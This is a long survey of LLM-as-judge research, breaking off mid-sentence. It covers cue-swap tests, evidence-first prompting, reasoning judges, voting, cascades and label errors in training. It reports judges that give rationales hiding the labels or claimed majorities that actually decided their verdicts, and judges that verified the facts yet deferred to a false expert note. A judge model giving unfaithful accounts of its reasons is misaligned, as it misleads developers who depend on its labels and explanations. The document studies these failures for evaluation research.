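Researchers look for unfaithful rationales by changing a cue, a piece of information irrelevant to quality. Suppose two responses explain why bread goes stale. Response A describes in detail how the starch slowly forms crystals. Response B explains this more briefly and adds advice on storage.

1. Hold the responses fixed. Both runs use the same two texts in the same order.
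2. Change one cue. In the first run, the prompt attributes A to a professional baker and B to an unknown source. In the second, it swaps these labels.
3. See whether the verdict moves. The judge picks A in the first run and B in the second.
4. Read the rationales. The first praises A for its precision, and the second praises B for being practical. Neither mentions the baker.

Only the labels changed, so at least one of the two verdicts depended on them. Its rationale left this out and so gave the wrong reason for the choice. Both rationales may still describe the responses correctly, since A is more precise and B is more practical. A third run with no labels would help show which verdict the labels had changed.

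| | Rationale mentions the cue | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict moves | The bias may be visible to a reader | The bias is hidden |
| Verdict doesn't move | The mention is misleading, or the judge considered the cue and dismissed it | No sign of bias from this cue |

The cue has to be truly irrelevant. A response's date matters if the question is about current tax rates, for example. Chance also has to be ruled out, because some judges change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice and subtract this background rate:

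$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed with the cue} - \text{share changed on repetition}$$

If 26 of 100 verdicts change when the cue is added and 10 change when the same prompt is rerun, the estimated effect of the cue is the difference, 16. This is slightly too low, because random variation sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused.

### Claimed authors and dates

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the test to two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. One set of invented labels dated a response to 2025 or 1950, and the other attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

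The paper measures the shift as the difference in how often the judge picks the first response before and after the labels are swapped. GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. The responses stayed in place, so position bias can't explain the shift.

| Labels (favoured one first) | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
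|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

These are net shifts, so a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The smallest shifts are weak evidence, because a shift of 4 points could come from just four pairs, and four random changes would all go the same way one time in eight. An expert label had a stronger effect than a human label. On the explanations, the expert label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points compared with an unknown source.

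None of the rationales mentioned a label, in any condition. They justified the verdicts by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

*The Silent Judge* treats these rationales as CoT, but it prompts the judge to give its verdict first and then a brief reason. If the judge kept to that order, the results are good evidence that explanations written after a verdict can hide its cause. They are weaker evidence about reasoning written before the verdict, because such reasoning might mention the labels more often.

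### Judges that name the cue

A larger study by the same group, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that some judges do mention the labels. It tested six judges on the same two sources, again with 100 pairs from each and the verdict before the reason, and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the results for dates, with the shift towards the response labelled 2025 measured in points.

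| Judge | Explanations: shift | Rationales that mention the date | Stories: shift | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

GPT-4o's shifts are the same as in *The Silent Judge*, so they aren't additional evidence. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date.

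When Gemma and Qwen judged explanations, the date appeared in about half of their rationales, but it shifted their preferences as much as those of the judges that never mentioned it. When they judged stories, the date rarely appeared in their rationales but still shifted their preferences by about 30 points. Education had the strongest effect, shifting Qwen's preferences by 74 points towards stories attributed to educated authors, though only 13% of its rationales mentioned education.

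With ethnicity, the pattern reversed. Qwen mentioned the label in 46% of its rationales for explanations and Gemma in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. No judge mentioned gender, and the shifts were small and inconsistent, between −6 and +4 points. So whether a rationale mentions a cue doesn't show whether the judge used it.

The acknowledgement rate is also hard to interpret on its own because it covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. A rationale can be truthful without mentioning a label that made no difference. The rate at which rationales mention the label among pairs where the verdict changed would be more informative.

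A judge may also mention a cue in order to reject it. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer response B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that this claim doesn't change its assessment and picks A, the better response. Its rationale is probably truthful here, but confirming this would require comparing its verdict with one from the same prompt without the claim. Across all pairs in that test, claimed majorities changed 6 of 100 of its verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance.

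*The Judge Who Never Admits* concludes that open-weight models sometimes disclose the cues they rely on, while closed models almost never do. The difference comes almost entirely from Gemma's and Qwen's explanations. Llama 3 is also open, but no cue appeared in more than about 8% of its rationales. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google but behaved differently. Six models are too few to separate the effect of openness from other differences in training.

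### Writing down the evidence before scoring

If a judge tends to find reasons for a choice it has already made, it might help to collect the evidence before it can state a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this idea on summaries. They call a judge cue-invariant if a cue $C$ affects neither the verdict $v$ nor the rationale $e$ while the texts $X$ stay the same:

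$$P(v \mid X, C) = P(v \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here $\phi$ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how closely its wording matches a label. A judge can be truthful and still fail the second condition, for example by openly writing "I chose A because an expert wrote it." Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

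In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries, which were paraphrases of each other. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the document. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the pairs under five conditions: no labels, these labels, swapped labels, a credible but uninformative badge, and swapped labels that were then corrected.

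Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The second lists four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). In the third, their remedy, the judge works in three stages. It first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, without giving a score or verdict. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change. Finally, it adds up the scores to reach a verdict. The table gives the range across the five judges, each of which made 1,000 comparisons per condition.

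| Prompt | Ties without labels | Ties with labels | Picked the summary labelled as a language model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 0% | 75–100% |
| Criteria | 71–84% | 8–22% | 66–92% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 83–93% | 4–9% |

Without labels, the judges had split almost evenly between the two summaries under the plain prompt, so the change is very large. With evidence first, the labels made almost no difference, and the few verdicts that weren't ties divided about equally. When the researchers corrected swapped labels after a first verdict, judges changed that verdict in 76–85% of cases under the plain prompt and in 5–22% with evidence first.

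The ties were mostly right. Two people who each compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a prompt that made the judge answer "tie" every time would look perfect in this test. The results don't show whether a judge that writes its evidence first can still find the better summary when there is one. A tie also gives a developer no preference label to train on.

The labels' effect is also unclear. Under the plain prompt, all five judges picked the first candidate more often with either the original or the swapped labels than with no labels. If the swap reversed the labels, a preference for language models can't explain both results. The paper describes the swapped-label results as movement with the label in one place and against it in another, so it doesn't resolve this.

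The criteria prompt did worse than the plain one when the cue was part of a summary's style. Tapwal and colleagues made one summary wordier or more assertive without changing its content. This moved 4–11% of verdicts towards that summary under the plain prompt, 8–14% under the criteria prompt and at most 2% with evidence first. They suggest that criteria such as fluency lead the judge to reward a confident tone. But the criteria prompt may not test reasoning before the verdict, because the output format printed in the paper puts the verdict before the explanation, even though the paper describes the reasoning as coming first.

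Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, did not measure the extra cost, and scored the rationales with an automatic measure whose results another scorer might not reproduce. The remedy is promising, but it needs a test on pairs where one response is known to be better.

When the cue is a label, a developer can leave it out of the prompt. Tone and length can't be left out because they are part of the response, so evidence-first prompting would be most useful for those cues.

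### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

Reasoning models write much more before their verdict than any of these prompts require. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 3.3 model trained on R1's outputs, and the ordinary models were DeepSeek-V3 and the original Llama 3.3. On four preference datasets, they added a false claim that most people prefer the worse response.

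They conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to this than ordinary ones, but in their results the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of eight comparisons within a family. Averaged over the four datasets, the claim lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and about 21 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. The original Llama lost about 37 points and the reasoning version about 28. These are still large losses. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost only 7, so other differences between models can matter more than reasoning.

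The results for position bias are similar. DeepSeek-R1 was 11 points more accurate on average when the correct response came last, and the paper emphasizes that reasoning models favour the last response, but the gap for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, was about 35 points. An irrelevant remark about the better response also harmed the reasoning models less on the two datasets where it harmed ordinary models most.

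Reasoning models were less affected by invented authorities than ordinary models in one comparison and more affected in another. On multiple-choice questions in four subjects, a false expert endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for DeepSeek-V3, but by 20 points for the reasoning version of Llama and 14 for the original. The reasoning models also differ from the ordinary ones in their other training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning.

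Wang, Lou and colleagues also read the two models' reasoning. Typically, they write, the model first makes its own assessment, then refers to the claimed majority, and gradually changes its standards until they support the majority's choice. This would be a clear case of reasoning that defends a biased choice, although they don't report how often it happened. Longer reasoning also created a new weakness. When the researchers inserted a phrase imitating a pause for thought between the two responses, the DeepSeek models favoured the later response more.

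Telling the judges to check themselves for bias helped somewhat. On one dataset, the five judges averaged 64% accuracy without the false claim about majority opinion and 47% with it. A general instruction to reflect on possible bias raised this to 57%, and a more specific one that included a warning about popular opinion raised it to 66%. Worked examples raised it to 74%, above the 64% measured without the claim. These gains shouldn't be taken as proof that the bias was removed, because the claim always favored the worse response. A judge that had learned to discount majority opinion could have used the claim as a hint to choose the other response.

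Lukassen and colleagues report figures for newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives the excess, which is the number of verdicts per 100 that each change altered beyond chance.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
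| Padding in the worse response | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding in the better response | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented source for the better response | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone in either response | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in the 2026 judges, but other effects have grown. Averaged over twelve tests, the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, slightly more than GPT-4o's 8.7. Some of these changes may be reasonable. The newer judges penalized padding and invented citations, some of which were implausible. An emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, and judges are supposed to consider clarity.

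All seven judges explained their choice before giving a verdict, with any hidden reasoning switched off or set low, so the improvement since 2024 doesn't measure the effect of adding reasoning. The study's closest comparison for that effect is with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 judges.

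| Change | Qwen3.8-27B, with explanation | Perplexity Decider, no text | Clef, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Swapped order | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Padding in the better response | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional tone in either response | 35 | 29 | 29 |

The decision models, which write no text, followed the claimed majority much more often, but reacted less to padding and tone. Writing an explanation may have helped Qwen resist the majority, since a judge that writes about the claim can reject it explicitly. But the decision models also had further training and received the request in a different form, and Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes.

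None of these experiments tests whether reasoning changes self-preference, which matters to developers who use one model both to write and to judge responses. Results for other biases are weak evidence here, because a judge's own style is part of the response, with no label that the judge could disregard.

### Judges that find the evidence and still defer

A judge might resist a false claim better if it could check the facts itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed its task, giving a verdict of pass or fail instead of a preference between two responses. Programs that checked the agent's results supplied the correct verdicts.

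Four judges each assessed every case three times without a cue, and the majority decision counted as the judge's verdict. They then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. They reversed about one in ten even when the cue was a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

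In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, both with and without the note. It passed the work with a score of 0.99 when the note was absent, but failed it with a score of 0.70 when the note was present.

Brown and colleagues had another language model compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. This model sorted the failures by whether the judge stopped looking too early, invented support for the note, or reached the right conclusion but deferred to the note anyway. For the two Claude judges, deference accounted for 67% and 75% of the failures. These shares depend on the sorting model, which is itself an LLM judge.

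The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in cases where they took more investigation steps, while the two open-weight judges changed theirs less often. The correlations are weak (between −0.27 and 0.23), and difficult cases may both require more steps and leave the judge less certain.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, since a reviewer may know something that the judge can't see. Brown and colleagues found that their attempts to reduce deference also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected an error. But deference is hard to defend when the judge has just confirmed the decisive fact. Similarly, a false reference answer leads some judges to mark correct work down.

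These failures suggest that the error often arises late, when the judge has found the information it needs and is weighing it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) supports this with its finding that judges with wrong verdicts often held the information for the right one internally. If so, asking for a longer explanation won't necessarily help, because the judge has already made the assessment but doesn't act on it. Removing the cue or basing the verdict on evidence recorded beforehand may help more. This inference is limited, though, because a model may contain information that it can't use reliably when it writes a verdict.

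### Accurate labels with unfaithful rationales

One could object that a developer needs correct labels, not truthful rationales, and this is reasonable up to a point. Whether a verdict is right is a separate question from whether the rationale reports its cause, and any combination of answers is possible. In the bread example, if A is the better response, the judge's first verdict is right even though the baker's name decided it. A judge that writes "I defer to the expert" and marks a successful migration as failed gives a truthful rationale for a wrong verdict.

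An explanation can improve a judge's labels even if it doesn't give the real reasons for the choice. For example, GPT-4o's small gain on MT-Bench from explaining before it chose is useful whether or not its explanations were faithful. A developer should therefore judge a prompt by how accurate the labels are, not by how sensible the explanations sound.

Rationales are also a poor way to filter out biased labels. If a developer discarded every label whose rationale mentions the supposed author or date, then with the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, this would remove nearly half of Qwen's verdicts in the ethnicity test, where the cue had almost no effect. It would keep all of GPT-4o's verdicts in the date test, where the cue had a large effect. The developer could identify the affected pairs directly by swapping the cue and comparing the verdicts.

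A judge that is right for an irrelevant reason on one test set may be wrong on another. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse response, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. When they added one to the better response, it fell to 31%. The judges were avoiding the citation in both cases, so their accuracy depended on which response contained it. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each cue on both responses, because a bias can look like good judgment when the cue is added only to the worse one.

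## Judges trained to reason, and what their labels do in training

A judge prompted to explain its choice writes the kind of explanation it has learned to write elsewhere, and nothing ensures that such explanations lead to correct verdicts. Training can change that by having the judge work through many pairs with known labels and making the reasoning that ended in a correct verdict more probable. Reasoning models learned to solve problems in much the same way, so their reasoning also differs from an explanation written only because the prompt asks for one.

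### How J1 learns to judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as judges. They made 22,000 response pairs with known labels for this training, without human annotators. About 5,000 pairs come from MATH, where the worse response is one that does not reach the correct answer. The other 17,000 start from real chatbot requests. A language model alters each request slightly and answers the altered version, and this answer becomes the worse response to the original request. Zeng and colleagues used a similar idea for LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

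Each pair of responses enters the same training batch twice, once in each order. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a script compares the verdict with the known label. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response gets 0.

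The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same pair and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of eight attempts pick the right response, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets $A = 0.58$ and each wrong one gets $-1.73$. Training then makes all the text of the six correct attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and all the text of the other two less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, that pair provides no training signal.

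The reward depends only on the verdict. A false argument that ends in the right choice gets the same reward as a sound one, so this training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

The table compares the trained judges with the models they started from and with three others. PPE is a benchmark with separate sets of pairs for human preference and for correctness. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that learned from the same pairs through DPO.

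| Judge | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% | 69.5% | 32.3% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 66.1% | 71.1% | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 56.6% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
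| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% | 90.6% | 68.9% |

For the larger model, training added 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preference, perhaps partly because of the training pairs. A judge can find the fault in a response to the wrong request by reading carefully, but two decent replies to the same request may differ only in ways that people weigh differently. The RewardBench gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

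Training the judge on both orders did little by itself to reduce position bias. On PPE's correctness pairs, the 8B judge changed its verdict when the order changed on 36.8% of pairs, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on each pair in one random order. The stricter reward lowered this to 28.7%, and accuracy in the first order fell by only 0.8 points. The 8B scores in the table match those of the version without the stricter reward.

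Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when its two separate scores put the better response ahead. At 8B it ranked 53.8% of the correctness pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge with the stricter reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. They conclude that pointwise judging does better on this measure, which counts every tie or reversal as an error. The pairwise judge reversed itself three times as often as the pointwise judge tied. If ties and reversals count as half right, the two judges score 58.5% and 58.3%, and at 70B the pairwise judge is slightly ahead.

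Training usually led the judges to list criteria, write their own reference answer, check the responses against it and then compare them, all in about 500 tokens. A more prescriptive prompt, which told the judge to plan its evaluation and then carry it out, gave similar accuracy. Because both responses are in the prompt, the judge can still copy a mistake from one of them when it writes its reference answer.

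### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing J1 with the original Llama models mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training on 22,000 pairs. Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test because a developer can switch their trained reasoning on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* ran this test on RewardBench with three small Qwen3 models, using the same prompts and both response orders. It also tried four additions with the reasoning off: a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rubric for each kind of task, seven worked examples, and a vote over several verdicts.

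The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average amount of computation, with the plain prompt as 1.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Vote | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
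| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation. The seven examples require far more computation because the judge has to process them again for every pair. The figure for references presumably leaves out the computation Claude used to write them. A reasoning judge may also be slower than a factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model can process its prompt in parallel but has to generate its reasoning one token at a time.

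Reasoning added 18.7 points on the hard chat pairs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-4o for an explanation lowered accuracy on the same category by 2.8 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because GPT-4o is a different model and started from a much higher score. The results fit the idea that trained reasoning is used to check whether a response follows the instruction, while a short explanation is mostly about how good each response looks.

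Safety is the exception. A rubric that describes a good refusal and penalizes refusing harmless requests beat reasoning by 7.6 points. Safety labels follow a policy, and a judge can't work out its details by reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on safety from reasoning (71.7% against 71.6%) but reached 84.5% with the rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both safety and hard chat even when it reasoned.

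Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent. It kept its verdict on 91.3% of pairs when the order changed, up from 83.4% without reasoning, and on 83.5% when the worse response became wordier, up from 73.9%. When the prompt falsely claimed that 90% of people prefer one response, the judge kept 91.8% of its verdicts, up from 86.6%. An irrelevant remark about volunteering at an animal shelter also changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it. Without reasoning, the false claim changed only 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than this remark did, and with reasoning it changed 2.0 more. Most of the improvement under the false claim therefore comes from greater consistency in general, rather than better resistance to majority opinion. This agrees with the mixed results for bias in larger reasoning models.

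### Votes that repeat the same mistake

In the Qwen3 test, voting tripled the cost and added less than a point. Voting ought to do better in theory. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs and its votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 = 3(0.7)^2 - 2(0.7)^3 = 78.4\%.$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) explains why the gain doesn't appear. The paper's model gives each pair its own probability that a sampled verdict is right. If the judge is always right on some pairs and always wrong on the rest, another vote only repeats the previous one. The paper measures this repetition with an error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that always agree. With $\rho = 0.7$, the model predicts 70.4% accuracy for the same majority of three, a gain of 0.4 points instead of 8.4.

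The measured correlations are that high or higher. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was 0.66–0.71 for repeated votes by MiniMax judges and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Predictions that assumed the votes were independent typically missed the observed accuracy by about 8 points, while those that used the measured $\rho$ missed it by less than one.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the point with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because voting wouldn't help a judge that is right less than half the time even if its votes were independent. Replacing the 1.7B model with the 4B one helped far more than adding votes, raising accuracy to 61.7%. Panels of judges from different model families were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent, consistent with Hossain and colleagues' findings.

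Voting can still remove some of the randomness in a judge's reasoning. Voting over 32 sampled verdicts, which takes 32 times the computation, raised J1's accuracy on PPE by only 1.5 points for the 8B model and 0.8 for the 70B model. Lee and colleagues, however, found that sampled rationales lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it rewards a judge for its own sampled reasoning.

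### Sending only uncertain pairs to a costlier judge

Paying for a second opinion is more worthwhile on pairs that the first judge is likely to get wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial typed decision model that outputs only probabilities. They compared it mainly with GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned briefly before giving its verdict. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

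The two judges' accuracy differed by about two points or less on chat quality, on safety, and on whether supplied evidence supports an answer, all of which can be judged from the text itself. JEV was less accurate on tasks where the judge has to work something out, by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

To decide which pairs need GPT-6, Li and colleagues show JEV each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities it gives each response. If the more probable response reaches a threshold such as 0.9, they keep JEV's verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing that verdict. The earlier $f(2)$ pair averaged 0.55, so it would go to GPT-6.

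| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o responses | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, correctness | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges make different mistakes there and JEV usually has low confidence when it is wrong. On the harder sets, the combination kept almost all of GPT-6's accuracy but saved much less money, since JEV had low confidence on most pairs. A developer could cut the bill for labelling ordinary chat data by nearly three quarters, but might as well send every pair to GPT-6 when labelling hard reasoning problems.

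The threshold has to suit the data. Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.7 for a version with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge. This version scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of those pairs. For the last two rows of the table, they labelled 100 pairs from each set and required that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stay within two points. This gave stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

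The method also depends on the judge's confidence being lower when its verdict is unreliable. Of the 95 pairs on which JEV's verdict changed with the order of the responses, only three had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Gemini 3 Flash, 64% of such reversals had a confidence that high, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let most of them through. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse response was more elaborately written. On those pairs, 26 of its 151 verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 were wrong.

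No threshold can remove the errors that both judges make. GPT-6 also made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. When asked to spot false claims in general prose without evidence to check against, JEV was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better (56.0%) and was even more confident, so sending it JEV's doubtful cases would not have helped.

### When nobody can check the answer

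J1 needs known labels for its rewards, and the developer who uses JEV needs some to set the threshold. For many questions, even experts can't supply reliable labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

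Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore used only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched an estimated 77% of the labels.

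The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were all within the range expected from guessing, although those two were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. Baig and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for four other models, and none of them improved at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time.

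The models struggled partly because they used the wrong standard. Each proposal responded to a research question, and the rubric told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Yet when both proposals in a pair responded to the same question, the models' written justifications suggest that the question drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

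The labels also have limits, because the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Models do much better at research tasks that return a measurement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code, and scored the models by the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the experimental computation (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, and a model that designs them can correct a bad idea when the result comes back, while a judge in *TASTE* gets no such feedback.

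### What label errors do in training

How much a wrong label matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that the judge flips labels at random at a rate $e$. The labels then prefer A with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p).$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. The preference is weaker but still points the right way. Rearranging the formula shows why:

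$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors shrink every preference's distance from one half by the same factor, and they never reverse a preference if $e$ is below one half. The table shows their effect on a preference of 0.9. The third column is the score gap that a reward model would learn from the labels, $\ln\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$. The last column, $1/(1-2e)^2$, is how many times more labels it takes to detect a slight preference.

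| Error rate $e$ | Preference in the labels | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

A developer can make up for random errors by collecting more labels, and since LLM judges are cheap, an accuracy of 80% may be good enough. Position bias has a similar effect to random error if the responses appear in random order, because their order is then unrelated to their content.

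Errors tied to a feature of the responses behave differently. Suppose that in a third of the pairs the worse response has a polished layout, like the solution that ends in −8, and the judge mislabels 60% of those pairs and none of the others. Its label accuracy is still 80%. But if people prefer the plain response in one of these pairs with probability 0.9, the judge labels it as better with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. Training on these labels therefore favours the polished response, and more labels of the same kind reinforce the wrong preference.

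Reinforcement learning can make this worse. The model in training writes new responses and gets a score for each, so it learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Responses that mislead the judge become more common than they were in the judge's test set, so its accuracy on that set no longer matches its accuracy on the responses it scores during training.

### Training against a reasoning judge

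*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning judges work better in training. It uses one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard for quality throughout. This model scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its scores. The Qwen3 judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120b graded those models' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

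The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO. For a true score $s$ and a predicted score $\hat{s}$, the reward was

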